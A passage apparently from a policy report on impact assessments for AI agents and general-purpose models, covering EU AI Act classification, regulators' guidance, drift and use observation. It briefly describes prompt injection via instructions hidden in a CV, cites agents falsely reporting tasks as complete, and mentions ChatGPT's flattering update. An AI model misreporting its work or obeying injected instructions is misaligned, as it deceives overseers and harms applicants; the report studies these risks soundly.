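The draft is less clear about where the combined system ends. Procedural functions can remain exempt if they are "genuinely separable" and do not feed into the decision. Under one paragraph, an agent's linked actions count together only if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. Under a later paragraph, read literally, no part of an agentic system can be exempt, so an agent could be high-risk even if it only schedules interviews.

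The rule also depends on what the provider intends, which the provider must establish before the system goes on sale. A manager's vague order to the assistant does not later change its classification. If the provider has consistently excluded hiring, as paragraph 12 of the same draft requires, the run-time check may detect a high-risk use of a system that was not legally high-risk until then.

### What regulators advise

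Official advice on agents is new. In answers available online in April 2026, the European Commission called its regulatory thinking about them "only preliminary", but said that a model's autonomy and use of tools could be decisive in designating it as having systemic risk.

Spain's data protection authority published a 71-page guide in February, which Nannini and colleagues describe as the first from an EU data protection authority to focus on how agents are built. The guide adopts a "rule of 2" from computer security, under which an agent without human oversight should do at most two of three things: process input from untrusted sources, access sensitive data and take actions that affect people.

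The employer's assistant breaks this rule because it reads CVs from strangers, has access to the personal details in them, and can send rejections. An applicant could hide an instruction in their CV to recommend them. An assessor could discover this problem on the day of purchase, without knowing what staff would ask for, and respond by letting the assistant draft emails but not send them. The rule is less helpful for choosing between agents, because many useful office agents will have all three abilities. In practice, following it mostly means keeping a person involved.

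The Spanish guide also says that an organisation should keep an agent's memories of different users and activities apart, set strict time limits on them and be able to erase them. What the assistant learns about forty applicants should not influence how it treats one of them as a customer next year.

The Dutch data protection authority warned in the same month that highly autonomous agents with broad access to systems pose serious security and privacy risks, and that organisations using them remain fully accountable for those risks. Singapore has published what Nannini and colleagues call the first national governance framework specifically for agents. They summarise its main ideas as limiting risks from the start, building risk management into the design and keeping people meaningfully accountable.

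The Spanish rule and Singapore's emphasis on early limits encourage organisations to restrict an agent's powers before using it, while the four-level scheme leaves many decisions until the agent is in use. An employer can use both approaches, but should probably start with the restrictions, which cost less and work even if no software detects that the assistant has begun hiring.

Employers may struggle to get the information they need for either approach. Nannini and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agent products, which found that fewer than 20% of developers disclosed formal safety policies and fewer than 10% reported external safety evaluations.

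### Agents that call other agents

Suppose the assistant uses another company's travel agent program to buy the train ticket, and that program finds a third company's payment service. The applicant has mentioned using a wheelchair, so the travel program now has health information and may pass it on. The employer's inventory lists only "book travel", and the travel company's inventory, if it has one, doesn't include job applicants.

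Nannini and colleagues point out that ISO/IEC 42005, the international guidance on AI impact assessments, calls for identifying people affected directly and indirectly but gives no method for following a chain like this. The number of systems to assess is also unclear. A main agent with three helpers could count as one system or four, depending partly on whether the helpers are sold separately.

The Commission's linked-systems rule is most useful when one provider has designed the whole chain. In this example nobody did, because the travel program chose the payment service while it was running. For high-risk systems, the AI Act relies on written agreements between providers and their suppliers, but no agreement can exist with a supplier the agent has only just found. Nannini and colleagues add that companies offering such tools fall almost entirely outside the Act's categories, so a provider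 cannot use the Act to make them cooperate.

After something goes wrong, each company may have only part of the evidence. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many-hands problem". The AI Act's duty to report a serious incident depends on a causal link to the system or model, which may be hard to establish when the agent, its tools and its settings come from different companies. The employer can reduce the problem by restricting the assistant to an approved list of services that have said what they do with the data, though the assistant would then sometimes fail to find the cheapest ticket.

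### Behaviour that drifts

An agent can also change after the inventory is complete. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change. The first is planned adaptation, such as choosing among tools that the provider has already tested and documented. The second is continued learning, in which the agent updates its model from what users do. The provider may then need to repeat its conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements. The third is unplanned drift, which can happen when the agent accumulates memories or finds new ways to combine its tools.

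Suppose the employer approves the assistant for shortlisting, and the assistant keeps a record of which applicants managers invite. It gradually learns to favour graduates of two universities, most of whom are men. Its purpose, tools and permissions have not changed, so the inventory is still correct. To detect this change in its behaviour, someone has to retest the assistant on the same applications as before.

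Suppose an AI assistant shortlists 40 of 200 women in a test at launch and 34 six months later. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so a difference of six between two single tests could easily be chance. If testers repeat each test twenty times and the average falls from 40 to 34, chance is very unlikely to explain the drop. They can repeat the launch test only if someone saved the assistant's original state, including its memory.

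That is roughly what Nannini and colleagues mean by traceable drift. They propose that providers regularly save an agent's tools, memory and rules, compare its behaviour with the original assessment, and reassess it when the difference exceeds a set limit. The records should not rely on the agent's account. The paper cites a study in which agents reported completing tasks when the systems they were working on showed they had not.

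Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot meet the AI Act's requirements. If the provider can't tell whether the agent still behaves as it did when assessed, it can't show that the agent is still accurate or that human oversight still works. The reasoning is sound, but the conclusion applies only to high-risk systems whose drift the provider can't trace. It also doesn't keep any agent off the market today, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules.

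Elsewhere the paper describes a more modest requirement. Providers must identify the risk of drift, document how they reduce it and monitor whether those measures are working, but they do not have to solve the problem before they sell an agent. How closely they must monitor drift will depend partly on technical standards that are mostly unfinished. Nannini and colleagues say no one has yet published the evaluation tools needed to demonstrate compliance for groups of agents that work together.

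## Adapting the assessment to a model with many uses

Before a company can make an inventory of an agent's actions, it often has to assess whatever its staff will do with a general-purpose model it has bought. *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024) describes how more than 60 companies do this, drawing on a workshop, meetings and interviews at the Future of Privacy Forum, a US non-profit. The companies spoke anonymously. Many were members of the forum, so they are probably better prepared than most.

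Most of the companies consider unintended uses as well as intended ones, but many said they could not anticipate all the risks of a general-purpose model. The model's many uses also make it hard to rate how likely each risk is. Asking the developer doesn't always help, because some developers withhold details for commercial reasons and sometimes the person who answers is a salesperson who doesn't know. Companies may also scrutinise well-known suppliers less closely, which would be worrying because those suppliers make most of the leading models.

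Companies struggle to assess every use separately, so a growing number write one assessment for a group of "comparable" uses. Colorado's AI law, passed in 2024, contained similar wording. Berrick found little guidance on what makes uses comparable, and companies can easily misjudge it. The hypothetical employer's assistant could summarise customers' complaints about late parcels and employees' complaints about a manager. The two tasks look alike, but a mistake in the second could end someone's career, and an employee may fear retaliation if the summary reveals who complained. One assessment could cover both only if the employer applied the stricter safeguards to the parcel complaints too.

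Researchers and public bodies have tried to adapt impact assessments to models with many uses by listing uses in advance, observing them after release, and assessing effects on society as a whole.

### Categories of use, misuse and abuse

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary framework for managing AI risk has four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. In the Map step, an organisation documents what a system is for and where it will run. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and their colleagues rewrote that step for developers of general-purpose models in the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*.

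A developer that follows their version lists the reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses of its model, even if the model has no intended purpose. The abuses include disinformation, illegal content and help with cyber, chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The developer then describes each use, or at least each broad category of use, in a standard format, such as the OECD's format for classifying AI systems. The OECD's own document classified the language model GPT-3 for a single use. For each category, the developer considers harm to individuals, groups and society, using questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as how people could use the system for surveillance.

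This replaces a known purpose with a finite set of categories, but it is hard to decide how broad each one should be. "Hiring" covers both polishing a job advertisement and rejecting an applicant, yet a developer who separates every such pair will never finish. The work also takes many people. The Berkeley profile recommends a team with members from product development, security, law, marketing and ethics, plus social scientists and historians where appropriate. Such a team is affordable for a large developer but not for a town council that has bought a chatbot.

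Unlike most methods that start from uses, this one can reveal a catastrophic hazard, because its list includes weapons. Developers also check for conditions that could make harm severe, such as the same failure occurring in many critical services at once. The list is less useful for emergent hazards, since nobody can list an ability they haven't imagined. The profile therefore adds open-ended testing and a "margin of safety" between the worst plausible failure and the level of risk the developer considers unacceptable. Engineers similarly build bridges to carry more than the heaviest lorry they expect, but they know roughly how much lorries weigh. Developers have no comparable basis for deciding how much margin an unknown ability requires.

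The profile's guidance was tested retrospectively on existing models. This can show whether a developer could follow the steps, but it is weak evidence that the steps would have revealed anything unexpected, because the testers already knew much about what the models could do.

### Use case, use and context

A deployer needs a smaller assessment. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, a paper by IBM researchers, divides the question of what a model is for into three parts. The use case is a broad domain of the kind that laws regulate, such as hiring and promotion. The use is the specific problem to solve, such as analysing videos of job interviews. The context is who operates the model, who sees the output and where it goes. For example, sending the interview analysis outside the company creates additional risks.

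The researchers also distinguish a use from a task, which is the technique that solves the problem. The distinction helps with Berrick's question about comparable uses. Summarising parcel complaints and summarising complaints about a manager are the same task, but they differ in use and context, so they should not share a form without good reason.

The scheme saves work by treating the model, its training data and its instructions as separate sources of risk. If the employer has measured how often a model invents facts, it can reuse that figure for every use of the model and only has to decide how much invented facts matter in each one. They are a serious problem in a contract summary but hardly matter in a brainstorming session.

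To show how this would work, the researchers chose five risks and asked a panel of five specialists when each risk should raise concern. The panel named fourteen conditions, which the researchers turned into questionnaires for three stages: defining the use, acquiring the model and putting it into use. Their example is a chatbot that answers questions at a tourist attraction's visitor centre. If strangers can type into the chatbot and see its replies, the questionnaire flags the risk that someone will manipulate it with hidden instructions. The researchers suggest also flagging when the model's documents don't mention any check for toxic content, since a missing mention isn't evidence that the model is safe.

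That example covers three risks, and the paper reports no trial with project teams. The method may also become unwieldy with more risks. Researchers at MIT maintain a catalogue of 967 risks, and at almost three conditions per risk, a catalogue of that size would require about 2,700 conditions.

The scheme only slightly relaxes the need for a known purpose, because somebody must still state each use before anyone can assess it. It leaves out effects on jobs, communities and the environment, which the researchers say need other methods. It is also poorly suited to catastrophic hazards. The visitor centre could record under "model" that the developer had found strong hacking skills, but risks are judged by their relevance to the use, and hacking is irrelevant to questions about opening hours.

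### Harm lists from language models

Listing many possible uses takes people a long time, but a language model can do it in seconds. *ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to generate uses of facial recognition and sort them by risk level under the EU AI Act. In nine user studies, 25 practitioners found the uses realistic, though often unfamiliar, and judged the risk levels to be 94.5% accurate. But people checking a list can judge only the uses on it, so finding missing uses requires a second list from another source.

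For *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024) collected harms reported in news articles from 266 outlets in 30 countries and sorted them into ten categories. They then gave several models 514 descriptions of AI technologies and had each model name one harm per description. The table shows GPT-4's results for six of the categories.

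| Kind of harm | Share in news coverage | Share in GPT-4's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Societal, such as disinformation | 42% | 27% |
| Privacy | 17% | 24% |
| Economic, such as lost jobs | 10% | 25% |
| Weak regulation or accountability | 7% | Under 1% |
| AI content that people cannot detect | 2% | None |
| Unsafe autonomous systems | 1% | None |

Because GPT-4 gave only one harm per technology, the zeros show only that it never put those harms first, and a request for twenty harms might have produced them. GPT-4 is also an old model, so its specific omissions may matter less than the fact that raters judged 99% of its answers very plausible. A list can be convincing and still omit harms. For example, in *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (2024), GPT-4 named the loss of drivers' jobs as the harm from driverless cars, while a much smaller model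 that the researchers had trained on news coverage named crashes.

Newer tools also miss risks. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) compares lists of risks generated by language models with 244 risks of companion chatbots that 45 AI practitioners thought of in workshops. Only 108 of the practitioners' risks (44%) matched anything in the generated lists.

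Zhou and colleagues' own tool tries to find overlooked people as well as overlooked risks. A language model plays someone with a stake in the chatbot, such as its designer, and names others whom the chatbot affects. The model then plays those people too, and these agents share the risks they identify with one another. An agent playing a product manager suggested that the chatbot might not fit existing computer systems, while one playing a parent suggested that a child might come to depend on it and stop making friends. Snap listed a similar risk for My AI only in its fifth assessment. Raters scored the tool's best results about 1.1 points higher for novelty on a five-point scale than those of a single model. But Zhou and colleagues evaluated only risks that matched one a practitioner had identified, so the scores don't cover the 136 risks that every tool missed.

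A second experiment tested whether such a list helps people think of further risks. Eleven teams of young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, read a list of risks and worked out what might follow from them. The six teams with the tool's list identified 21.1 risks on average, and the five with the practitioners' list identified 15.6. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate consequences, so the difference came entirely from later, indirect ones. Eleven teams is a small sample, and identifying more risks isn't necessarily better. The teams with the practitioners' list did slightly better on privacy and security, so it may help to give people both lists. The researchers warn against submitting the tool's output to regulators as a substitute for evidence from real people.

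Human experts also miss risks. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined about 460,000 model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models on Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of others. The study compared the risks that developers mentioned with those in MIT's catalogue and with 869 recorded incidents. Malicious use, such as fraud with faked videos, accounted for 22% of the incidents and 17% of the risks in MIT's catalogue, but only 4% of the risks developers mentioned. Incident records are also biased, because they come from news reports and miss slow or invisible harm. Still, a developer who writes only about bias and errors leaves out malicious use, which is a common source of harm.

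Assessors can also start from past incidents. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that compares a new product with 2,034 incidents by features such as technology, setting and users, and suggests the most relevant ones. A language model rated its suggestions above those of a generic method in 86% of comparisons. A language model had also supplied the ratings used to train the tool, so that figure partly measures agreement between machines. The 21 people who tried the tool pointed out considerations it had missed, and the researchers added 13 features, including vulnerable groups and existing safeguards.

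A search like this would probably have matched Grok's image editor with earlier apps for faking nude pictures. But it cannot find a hazard that has never caused an incident. A language model can easily add "helps someone grow a virus" to any list of risks, but the entry is only a guess until someone tests the model being assessed.

### What people actually do with a chatbot

After releasing a chatbot, providers can learn how people use it from their records of conversations. In December 2024 Anthropic published an analysis of a million conversations with Claude, made with a tool called Clio. A language model summarised each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and software grouped similar summaries. The model then named the groups and arranged them by topic. Coding was the largest area, and web and mobile app development alone made up about 10% of conversations. In some smaller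 groups, people asked Claude to interpret their dreams or run a fantasy game.

In September 2025, OpenAI and outside economists published a similar study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. A classifier sorted the messages so that no researcher had to read them. Nearly 80% of use was for practical guidance, information seeking or writing. Programming accounted for only about 4%, so one company's figures are a poor guide to how people use another's product. More than 70% of messages were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier.

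An assessor could have foreseen most of these uses in general terms, but a broad category can combine uses with very different risks. "Practical guidance", for example, includes both soup recipes and medicine doses. A small category can also contain many messages. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, but people were sending 18 billion messages a week, so about 340 million a week were in that category.

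The studies also leave out some of the people an assessor most needs to know about. OpenAI's sample excluded business accounts, users who gave their age as under 18 and users the company had banned, so it provides little evidence about office assistants, teenagers like those on Snapchat, or deliberate misuse. Clio shows a group only if it is large enough to protect its members' privacy, so it would not show one person planning an attack. Companies have to look for such people with other tools. Records of use also contain little information about non-users, such as the women whose photographs strangers gave to Grok.

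A deployer can do the same on a small scale. A month after launch, the employer can take a random sample of staff requests, which was impossible beforehand. If 12 of 1,000 sampled requests contain someone's health information, the employer can expect about 53,000 such requests among its 4.4 million a year, with a plausible range of roughly 27,000 to 92,000. This estimate provides the likelihood that was missing from the original form. However, sampling requires the employer to read its staff's conversations, which has privacy risks that need their own assessment.

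Few outsiders can do this, because providers share little. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a progress report by Tanjaya and Pratt for the non-profit Partnership on AI, recommends that companies share information on use by region, sector and purpose, support research on effects such as changes in employment, report incidents and policy violations, and publish user feedback. Tanjaya and Pratt found more than 70 examples of organisations collecting or documenting such information, but no common standard and weak incentives to share it. If a model is open, so that anyone can download and run it, even its developer may have no records of how it is used.

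Researchers can also collect complaints without a company's help. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) builds a classification of AI harms from Reddit comments. Reddit's users tend to be young, male, American and highly educated, so the classification probably under-represents harm to women, older people and people who don't speak English. The *International AI Safety Report* recommends crowd audits, in which ordinary users work together to find a product's harms. These audits could include some of the people missing from Reddit.

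Observation lets the assessor correct the form as uses and models change, so the method depends less on two of its conditions, a known purpose and stable behaviour. It works well for emergent behaviour that is frequent and fairly mild. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update days after releasing it because users noticed that it made ChatGPT excessively flattering, which the company had missed in testing. Observation is a terrible way to deal with catastrophes, though a provider may catch someone's early attempts to cause one. It also achieves nothing unless someone acts on what they see. X, for instance, could see what Grok was posting but let it continue for days.

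### Society as the object

Assessments miss some harms because each organisation's contribution is too small. At an assumed 0.3 watt-hours per request, the employer's assistant would use 1,320 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, less than many homes use. That is too little to justify rejecting the assistant, although the total across all employers could affect a power grid.

Several classifications of AI risk now include social and environmental effects. In the comparison by Rao and colleagues, these made up 18% of the risks in MIT's catalogue but only 4% of recorded incidents, and developers hardly ever mentioned them. The gap may reflect foresight more than exaggeration, because inequality rises over years and the news seldom reports it as an incident. But adding "environment" to an employer's form only produces another row marked "negligible", so someone has to assess these effects on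 a larger scale than one employer's purchase.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, takes a step in that direction with HUDERIA, a voluntary method that its AI committee adopted in November 2024. Assessors consider democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights. They first look for warning signs in the system's context, then consult the people it may affect, rate the possible harms and plan how to prevent or repair them. They rate severity using much the same criteria as the UN Guiding Principles.

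For the employment office that ranks jobseekers with a chatbot, HUDERIA would add questions that go beyond unfair rankings, such as whether a court could still review a decision that no official can explain. This loosens the requirement to identify the people affected, because everyone has an interest in working courts, including people who will never look for a job. But the method requires a long consultation and judgements that are hard to express in numbers. It also still starts from one system in one context, so an assessor would not add up the effects of a thousand offices. Like other human rights methods, it could help a developer rate a new weapons capability only after someone had discovered it by other means.

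Environmental law has a method for assessing whole plans as well as single projects. Under a 2001 EU directive, public authorities must carry out a strategic environmental assessment of certain plans and programmes, such as a regional transport plan, before they approve the individual projects. Someone assessing the whole plan can ask whether the region needs six bypasses or a railway, and not just how to protect a wood from one bypass. The authority must consider cumulative effects and reasonable alternatives, consult the public, and monitor the results to catch unforeseen damage early.

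A government that planned to put one chatbot in all its employment offices could do the same. It could pool the offices' results to look for small biases. It could also consider whether every office should depend on one model, which no single office can decide. With two models, a hidden flaw in one would affect about half as many people, but the government would have to buy and test both.

Strategic assessment thus depends less on a bounded setting and an identifiable group. It could reveal one kind of catastrophic hazard, the simultaneous failure of many services that share a model. It would not reveal that a model can break into operating systems, because it examines how widely offices use the model and doesn't test what the model can do. It is also slow. A transport plan may last twenty years, but the chatbot's provider may replace the underlying model before the public consultation closes.

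A deeper weakness of the analogy is that strategic assessment needs a plan and an authority that can change it, whereas ten thousand private employers can come to depend on one model without anyone having planned it. Public procurement is the exception. Dutch public buyers had enough influence to get Microsoft to change Copilot, but they left open whether so many public bodies should rely on the same assistant.
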